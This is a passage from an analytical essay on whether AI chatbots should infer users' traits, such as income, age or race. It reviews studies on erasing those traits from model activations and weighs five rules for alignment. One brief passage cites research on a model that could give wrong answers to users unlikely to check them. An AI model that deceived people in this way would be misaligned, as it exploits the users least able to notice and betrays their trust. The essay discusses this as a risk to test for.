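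He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that linear erasure always involves this choice when the trait correlates with the information worth keeping. In a test, they erased information about whether a chest tube was present from a model's representations of X-rays, but a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. This may also explain why some of BERT's bias returned, since gender correlates with profession.

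He and colleagues propose removing only what the activations reveal about the trait beyond what the useful information already reveals. This preserves more of the model's usefulness, but the useful information can still give the trait away. In the example, suppose someone has to pick out the low-income user from a pair in which only one is low-income. If they knew only whether each user worked shifts, and tossed a coin when both or neither did, they would be right 80% of the time.

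No edit to the activations can change that, because Dana's remark is still in the conversation. Job applications raise the same problem. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) describes a test in which language models guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from anonymised résumés. Gemini 3 Flash became worse at guessing ethnicity when the researchers removed the languages a candidate spoke, and worse at guessing gender when they removed hobbies and activities. The company could delete Dana's remark about shifts before the model reads it, but she made the remark so that the chatbot would suggest suitable dates.

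### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Removal might still be worthwhile if it reliably stopped a trait from affecting replies. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether race and gender affected models' hiring decisions, using real résumés for IT jobs and changing only the names and pronouns. When a simple prompt told the models not to discriminate, they treated the groups almost equally. But when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

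The researchers then edited the activations of four open models. They used a separate set of artificial examples to find directions for race and gender. At every layer and every token, they set the activation's score along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averaged 3 and the other 1, every candidate would get 2. They chose the midpoint because, in early trials, setting the score to 0 had left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

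The gaps always fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only racial cue in the résumés was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of the historically Black Howard University. This suggests that the directions captured something more general than names.

They measured the effect on general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. The table also shows the share of candidates each model accepted in the realistic setting.

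| Model | Change in exam score (points) | Accepted before the edit | Accepted after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias. That is hard to believe for the smaller Gemma-3 model. Raising one group to the other's level would increase the overall rate by only about half the gap between them, but this model's rate rose by more than 13 points. The edit probably also changed how the model judged candidates in general.

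The traits in this experiment belonged to job candidates, not to the person using the model. The researchers aimed only to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, not to remove every trace of them. Dana's complaint is about an estimate that influences nothing, so achieving that aim would not answer it.

### Removing cues about the user

The study of film recommendations by Yan and colleagues is closer to Dana's case because its cues came from the user. The researchers also tried to remove the cues' influence in three small models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. They used dialogues with two kinds of cue, such as race and age, and calculated a direction for each kind from the average difference between cued and neutral dialogues. They then removed one direction while the model wrote its recommendations, and counted the films that fitted a stereotype of any group.

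They also varied the strength of the edit. At strength 1, it removes the component exactly, as in the two-number example. At strength 5, it subtracts five times as much, so Dana's score of 2.6 would become −10.4. That would mark her as very unlikely to be poor, rather than just removing the inference about her income.

In Qwen's dialogues with cues about race and age, exact removal of the race direction reduced the share of race-associated films by 5.9 percentage points. At strength 5, the reduction was 12.8 points. The exact-removal result is better evidence that this direction matters, because at strength 5 even random directions changed the films' general themes.

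The edit significantly reduced the targeted kind of film in seven of the 18 combinations of model, pair of cues and target, and it left the other kind unchanged in only three of those seven. It worked best in Mistral, where removing gender cut gender-associated films by 16.9 points and hardly affected race-associated ones. In Qwen, removing race also reduced age-associated films by about 10 points.

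Editing the activations often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics. But in Llama's dialogues about race and gender, the instruction reduced gender-associated films by 7.6 points, while the edit did not reduce them.

General ability fell only slightly. On 500 exam questions, scores fell by at most 0.6 points with exact removal and 2.8 points at strength 5. But exam questions are a poor test of what users would lose, because they rarely require a model to adapt its answer to the person asking.

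Yan and colleagues did not check whether a probe could still read race or gender after the edit. Their results show that engineers can sometimes weaken a cue's influence, but not that the model has stopped making the inference. If the model still makes it, a later change could bring the influence back. Tripathy and Buckmann made their even-handed mortgage model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 added parameters in a single layer. They also could not trace the racial difference in the model's activations to specific features, so it is unclear what an engineer should remove.

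Engineers can also correct an estimate instead of removing it. In their study of stereotypes, Neplenbroek and colleagues used a probe's weights to steer the model towards the group a user had stated, which counteracted the effect of stereotypical hobbies and foods. This could help Dana if she had said she was a surgeon, but not if she preferred to keep her job to herself.

### What a good reply depends on

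Removing information makes a model much worse at predicting text when the model needs that information to process language at all. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of seven models. They then measured how many bits each model needed to predict a byte of text, which is roughly one character, so lower is better. The 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA went from 0.62 to 1.96, while removing random directions made no difference. Pythia 6.9B went from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 it would have scored by ignoring the context and guessing from how common each token is.

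In many languages, personal traits are part of the grammar. A Spanish speaker who writes "estoy cansada" has said that she is tired and, through the final *a*, that she is a woman. A model that could not represent her gender might reply with the masculine "cansado". It could often avoid this by rephrasing its reply, but it could not accurately translate her sentence into another language that marks gender without registering the ending. Forms of address raise a similar difficulty, because German speakers choose between *du* and *Sie*, and Korean and Japanese speakers choose among several levels of politeness, partly according to age and status.

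Advice often depends on inferences too. A child and an astronomy student who ask why the moon changes shape need different explanations, and few children begin by giving their age. Yan and colleagues warn that removing the influence of age could take away suitable or protective recommendations along with the stereotypes. Beginners would also suffer, since they often don't know enough to say what they need explained.

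Distress is even harder to separate from the meaning of a message. Suppose Dana writes that she has stopped sleeping, sees no point in making plans and wants to cancel her trip to Hawaii. A reply that only explained the refund policy would miss the most important thing she said. A model that failed to infer her distress would be misunderstanding her more than respecting her privacy.

Holmov and colleagues found that a model's estimate of a user's intent also affects whether it refuses harmful requests. Removing that estimate could therefore weaken a safeguard.

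### Estimating age on purpose

Some companies now estimate users' ages deliberately. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system that predicts whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, based on signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how it is used. If the system classes an account as a minor's, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. Adults wrongly classed as minors can restore full access by confirming their age, for example with a selfie.

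Here, unlike with the estimate of Dana's income, the company wants the answer, acts on it and lets people dispute it, although they may have to hand over more personal information to do so. Erasing age from the chatbot's activations would not necessarily stop such a system, because it can work from account records.

The law does not always require companies to guess users' ages. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, gives operators of companion chatbots extra duties to users they *know* to be minors, such as reminding them at least every three hours to take a break. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to protect them, but under Article 28 the platforms do not have to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor. The UK's Online Safety Act is stricter about pornography. Since July 2025, services that allow it have had to use highly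 effective age checks, which can include estimating a person's age from their face. A general ban on inferring age would rule out estimating age from faces, as well as OpenAI's system.

### Cheap and costly removals

As a rough guide, removing an inference loses less if someone could fully understand the message without making it. Anyone can understand Dana's question about flights, including the remark about shifts, without forming a view of her income. Similarly, anyone can judge a job candidate's programming experience without inferring the candidate's race. In the hiring experiment, three of the four models lost about one exam point or less when the researchers neutralised race and gender. But nobody can fully understand "estoy cansada" without noticing the speaker's gender, or the message about cancelling the trip without noticing that something is wrong.

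How much is lost by removing an inference depends on the conversation as well as the trait. A user's race is irrelevant to a list of flights but can matter in a question about skin conditions, which may look different on darker skin. If Dana asks whether she can afford three weeks of unpaid leave, her income is central to the answer. Removing inferences about users' income from every conversation might also make the model worse at discussing other people's incomes, since the direction that represents a user as poor may overlap with the one for poverty in general. Edits that apply only to certain tasks, such as screening résumés, would avoid some of this damage, but the developers of a general chatbot can't know in advance what its users will ask.

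For some traits, the chatbot could ask instead of guessing. Before advising Dana about unpaid leave, it could ask for her budget, and she could decide how much to reveal. She would have to send one more message, but the advice would probably be better than advice based on a remark about shifts. Asking works less well for age, because children can lie about it, and for distress, because people often don't recognise it in themselves or don't want to name it.

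## Should alignment restrict what a model infers, or only what it does?

*Alignment* is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend and in ways that are good for them. A developer who wanted to treat Dana properly could adopt any of five rules:

1. **Judge only outputs.** The model may infer anything, provided that it treats users well.
2. **Restrict purposes.** The model may not use certain traits for certain tasks, such as income for choosing which flights to show.
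3. **Keep no record.** Neither the model nor the company may store inferences about users or pass them on.
4. **Form no inference.** The model may not estimate the trait at all.
5. **Show and correct.** The model may estimate traits, but users can see the estimates and change them.

A developer could combine several of these. Only the last two would change anything for Dana, because her reply is the same as everyone else's and nobody stores the estimate of her income.

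### What developers ask now

The current version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave, dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document is organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

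Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the new instructions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model should use what it knows about a user to adapt its replies, but it should not overgeneralise, override the details of a request or give away private information. Where possible, it should work the information in silently or naturally. This spares users awkward reminders of what the chatbot has stored about them, but makes it harder for them to notice when an assumption has shaped an answer.

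An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) told the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. The new version warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The worry is that the model will replace the user's judgement with its own, not that it will hold a private opinion of the user.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. It says Claude should adjust its replies if there are signs that a user is a minor, but should avoid unfounded assumptions about age based on indirect or inconclusive information. The second instruction comes closer to restricting the inference itself, because it sets a standard of evidence for an assumption, much as Basu and Schroeder do for human beliefs. But Claude could follow it in every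 reply while its activations still contained a poorly supported estimate of the user's age. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, so the instruction is not evidence of what Claude infers.

### Judging only outputs

This rule suits anyone who thinks only conduct can wrong a person. A developer can check compliance by giving the model pairs of conversations that differ only in cues about the user and comparing the replies. The tests have to include questions that users might ask later, and rare effects are easy to miss. If an income estimate changed the answer to only one question in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 randomly chosen questions for a 95% chance of finding the effect. Even then, unusual wordings could bring out a bias that ordinary questions don't, as happened with the mortgage model.

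A developer who cares only about outputs still has reason to look inside the model. Choi and colleagues point out that a model that tracks what users know could give wrong answers to people who are unlikely to check them. Those users would not notice, and a tester might not think to imitate them. If the activations showed that the model was estimating whether users could check its work, the developer would know what to test.

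The main objection is that the rule permits any amount of hidden contempt. A model that marked every shift worker as stupid but answered them all helpfully would comply. Defenders of the rule can accept this because they think a product owes its users only good treatment. Their opponents think being ranked is itself bad treatment. A developer who adopts this rule has therefore already decided against Dana without giving her a reason.

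### Some traits for some purposes

People often accept that a fact about them is relevant in one setting and not in another. A doctor may take a patient's age into account, but an employer usually may not. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* makes this distinction the basis of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the kind of information, who receives it and on what terms. Babic and Johnson King's account of fairness also supports this distinction, since a company that used income to decide which customers get a careful answer would show less concern for some of them.

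Anthropic already tells Claude to refuse if a business building a product on it asks it to discriminate illegally against users based on protected characteristics such as race.

Researchers can check compliance by changing only the trait and keeping everything else the same, as they have done with names on résumés. This works well for hiring or lending, where the decision is clear and the relevant facts are few. It works less well when other information can stand in for the trait. A chatbot that is barred from using income could still show fewer direct flights to people who mention working shifts. If the rule covered everything that correlates with income, the chatbot could hardly use anything Dana told it.

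Another objection is that people want models to adapt to them. One man in the study by Chen and colleagues asked what to wear to a party and kept getting suggestions for dresses, because the model had classified him as a woman. He would have been happy with stereotypical suggestions for men.

However, users may lose less than developers expect if a model is restricted in how it uses their traits. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), human judges decided which traits, extracted by a model from real people's conversations, should affect the reply to a new request. Five language models judged 20% to 40% more of the traits relevant than the humans did. In 54.6% of cases, people thought the personalised reply was no better than a generic one, although model raters usually preferred the personalised version. A developer who relied on the models' ratings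 would overestimate what users lose when a model ignores their traits.

### Records and recipients

A ban on storing or sharing inferences fits the view that people lose privacy only when someone gains access to their information. Mühlhoff thinks companies gain power over the public by being able to make predictions about almost anybody, and the ban would limit that power too. The ban is the easiest of the five rules to check, because saved notes and transfers leave traces that an auditor can find without interpreting activations.

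*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users, 96% of them without being asked. About half (52%) contained psychological insights about the user, and 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. But 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said, so it may be hard to tell which notes a ban on recording inferences would cover. For example, "swaps shifts in order to travel" summarises Dana's message and "has a low income" is an inference from it, but "needs flexible dates" could be either.

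Many of the inferences that models draw from people's chat histories are also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues had a model classify why human judges had been unsure about extracted traits. The most common reason, at 54%, was overgeneralisation, such as concluding from a single translation request that someone was learning French. In another 16% of cases, the model that extracted the trait had mistaken details of a task for facts about the user, as when it credited someone with the marketing experience in a fictional cover letter. The researchers then trained a small program to flag poorly supported traits and had the original model revise them. In a test on 250 traits, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. A company that wanted to keep some notes could use a similar check to avoid storing the guess that Dana the surgeon is poor.

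Users seem to care a good deal about who receives an inference. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and ran their chat histories through a program that drew inferences about them. Each participant rated about a dozen of these inferences. They chose half, and the program added the most sensitive of the rest. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average comfort was 3.75 if the chatbot company used an inference to improve their conversations, but 2.58 if advertisers used it and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on their behalf. Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the chatbot company but not with the others. Some also wanted an inference to expire once the task it came from was over.

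Under this rule, a company that still has Dana's message can regenerate a deleted estimate in seconds. To protect her, the rule would also have to limit how long the company keeps her conversations, or forbid it from analysing them to make such estimates.

### Forbidding the inference

Only a ban on forming the estimate would fully satisfy someone who thinks the estimate itself wrongs Dana. Schroeder's account would support a ban on false and belittling estimates, if a model can believe things. Rumbold and Wilson's account of privacy would support a ban on working out facts that people want to keep to themselves.

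A ban on inferring certain traits would be very hard to enforce. A probe that seems to find a trait may only be detecting the user's wording, and a better probe might find a trait that the first one missed. Attempts to erase a trait from a model often leave traces of it or remove something useful. And if developers train a model until their probes no longer detect a trait, the model may still represent it in another form, which makes later probe results less trustworthy.

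Perhaps users could prevent the inference themselves by being careful about what they write. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond PII* with 240 people in the United States. Each participant read four short texts in the style of online comments and rated how likely a language model would be to infer each of eight traits, such as income or occupation. A model could actually infer only one of the eight from each text. The researchers then told participants which trait it was, asked how concerned they would be about including such a text in a chatbot conversation, and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer the trait.

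On average, participants recognised the trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. They did best with location, at 67%, and worst with occupation, at 21%. Their rewrites prevented the inference in only 28% of cases, compared with 50% for ChatGPT's rewrites, which used a simple instruction. Most participants paraphrased, which usually failed because the clue remained. One text mentioned that people respected the writer "driving them around", which suggested a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still inferred the occupation. Making the wording vaguer or more general worked at least about two-thirds of the time.

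Dana could have used that approach by writing that she needed two weeks' notice to get time off. The chatbot could then have suggested suitable dates without learning about the shifts. But she would have had to realise beforehand that "shifts" was a clue to her income, and the results suggest that most people would not.

Another objection to a ban is that it would police thought. George Sher argues that people may think whatever they like as long as they don't act on it, and a rule about a model's activations looks like a rule about thinking. But freedom of thought protects people, who need to be able to consider ugly or mistaken ideas without fear, and a government that punished thoughts would have to guess at them or extract confessions. A travel chatbot has no obvious interest in the freedom to estimate incomes, and its developers already change its internal workings whenever they train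 it.

The objection is more convincing when made on behalf of people who use models. A historian might ask a model what an anonymous letter reveals about the writer's schooling. Someone who runs an open model on her own laptop is using it to help her think, and a general ban on inferring education would limit what she could work out. Lawmakers could avoid this by restricting the ban to companies' inferences about their own customers' education.

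Enforcing a ban on inferences could also invade the privacy that the ban is meant to protect. To check whether a chatbot estimates users' incomes, an inspector would have to read those estimates, which nobody had known about before. The inspector could use volunteers or invented users instead, but results for invented users have often not held for real ones.

### Showing the estimate

Letting users see and correct a model's estimates about them fits the view that the wrong lies in the design of the product, because users can't object to estimates that a company hides. It also fits Marušić and White's idea that people wrong others by refusing to reason with them, since a user who can see an estimate can dispute it. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Showing people what a model assumes about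 them would be one way to help them understand it.

Chen and colleagues built a display of this kind and tried it with 19 people, who used a chatbot to choose a party outfit, plan a trip and design an exercise programme. The participants used an ordinary version of the chatbot, one that showed the model's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and one that also let them change the estimates.

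Eight participants were surprised that the model made estimates about them at all or that the estimates were so accurate. Seven worried about their privacy, and some feared that advertisers would use the estimates. Even so, participants rated their desire to see the estimates at 6.11 out of 7 on average, and their desire for the controls at 6.00. The woman who had felt a little offended said that if the estimates were always there, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

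Participants also found unequal treatment when they used the controls. The same woman got better answers when she set her gender to male, and she was sad that the best settings didn't match who she was. Another participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days when he set his status to low. Neither could have discovered this from a single reply. The display was also right about men 70% of the time, compared with 59% for women.

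Most of the 19 participants were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology, so other people might be less interested in such a display. People who dislike the idea may also be less likely to volunteer for a study of it.

To check compliance, an auditor would have to confirm that the display matches what the model assumes and that corrections change the model's replies. If a correction changed the display but little else, as sometimes happened with Choi and colleagues' decoder, it would reassure Dana without helping her much.

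The best objection is that the rule would make the company read traits it had no need to read. To show Dana the estimate, the company would have to run a probe on her conversation, and she might be hurt by something she would otherwise not have noticed. Correcting the estimate could also be unpleasant, and one of Chen and colleagues' participants said a poor person might feel uncomfortable having to set their own status to "low". A display that saves nothing and stays off until the user asks for it would avoid most of these problems, but people who had never heard of user models wouldn't know to ask.

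### What discomfort can show

Most of the 215 inferences that Monteiro and colleagues showed their participants did not upset them. Average comfort was about 4 out of 5, and participants reported much more interest than distress. One compared the experience to reading a journal. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

The participants' discomfort resembles two of Dana's possible complaints. Of the 215 inferences, participants found 22 uncomfortable and inaccurate, and another 15 uncomfortable but accurate, including one about legal records that touched on a participant's gender identity. People were less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprised by them, with average comfort falling from 3.17 to 1.74. One woman said, "Oh, my God, it knows," when the program suggested that she might be socially isolated.

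The researchers' program drew the uncomfortable inferences for the study, and they may never have existed in ChatGPT's activations, so we can't conclude that they had been wronging people all along. If no person or system had made an inference before the session, it can't have wronged anyone before then, however upsetting it was to read.

Distress can also have causes other than being judged. One participant was shaken by an inference about how she had persevered while studying and caring for someone. She said it brought back memories of those struggles, and she was struck by how much she had told OpenAI.

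Even when an inference did exist earlier, the user's later feelings don't show whether it wronged them at the time. Suppose a man finds an old letter in which a colleague called him dull. It hurts him today, but whether the colleague wronged him by thinking so depends on what the colleague owed him then. A lack of distress doesn't show that no wrong occurred, either. If you merely laughed when you learned about the stranger who napped in your bed, he would still have wronged you. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 28% of participants were not at all concerned about any of the four inferences they saw, but the texts behind those inferences were not about them.

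People's reasons for objecting are more useful than their feelings, because Crawford's test asks whether people could reasonably object to a general rule for drawing inferences. In Monteiro and colleagues' interviews, 12 of the 18 participants objected to inferences that went beyond what they mainly used ChatGPT for, and nine questioned whether the system needed to know a particular thing. One man who used it for work saw no need for it to remember anything about his family. These reasons support limits on how companies use and keep inferences. Some participants objected to the system knowing something at all, and only those objections support a ban on forming inferences.

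### Would a fully informed user approve?

Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a model's adaptation to a user is probably legitimate if the user would endorse it when fully informed. Someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower and gets an exchange rate for the euro would probably approve. A traveller would not approve of a chatbot that falsely told her there were no direct flights because it inferred that she was poor. The test allows for differences between people, since one beginner may want simpler explanations and another may find them patronising.

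A model that applied the test itself would have to infer more about the user, because it would need to predict what she would think if she knew everything relevant. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Model Spec, OpenAI warns of a related danger, saying that a model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. It is therefore safer for developers to apply the test, since they can describe a behaviour to users and ask them about it.

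The test in its current form doesn't apply to Dana's case, because it concerns personalised behaviour and her reply is not personalised. It could be extended to ask whether she would endorse the model forming the estimate. A fully informed Dana would know that the estimate had changed nothing, that nobody would ever see it, and that removing it might make the chatbot worse at answering other questions. She might not mind the guess about her income, but if the model had inferred that she was uneducated, she might still refuse to endorse that inference.

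But a refusal from Dana would not show that the estimate wronged her. A fully informed student might refuse to endorse a fair but disappointing grade, and the teacher would not have wronged him. Choi and colleagues' test works for behaviour because users have a strong claim over how a product meant to serve them treats them. The two sides dispute whether users have any claim over what happens inside the product when it doesn't change how they are treated, and asking Dana for her approval assumes that she has such a claim.
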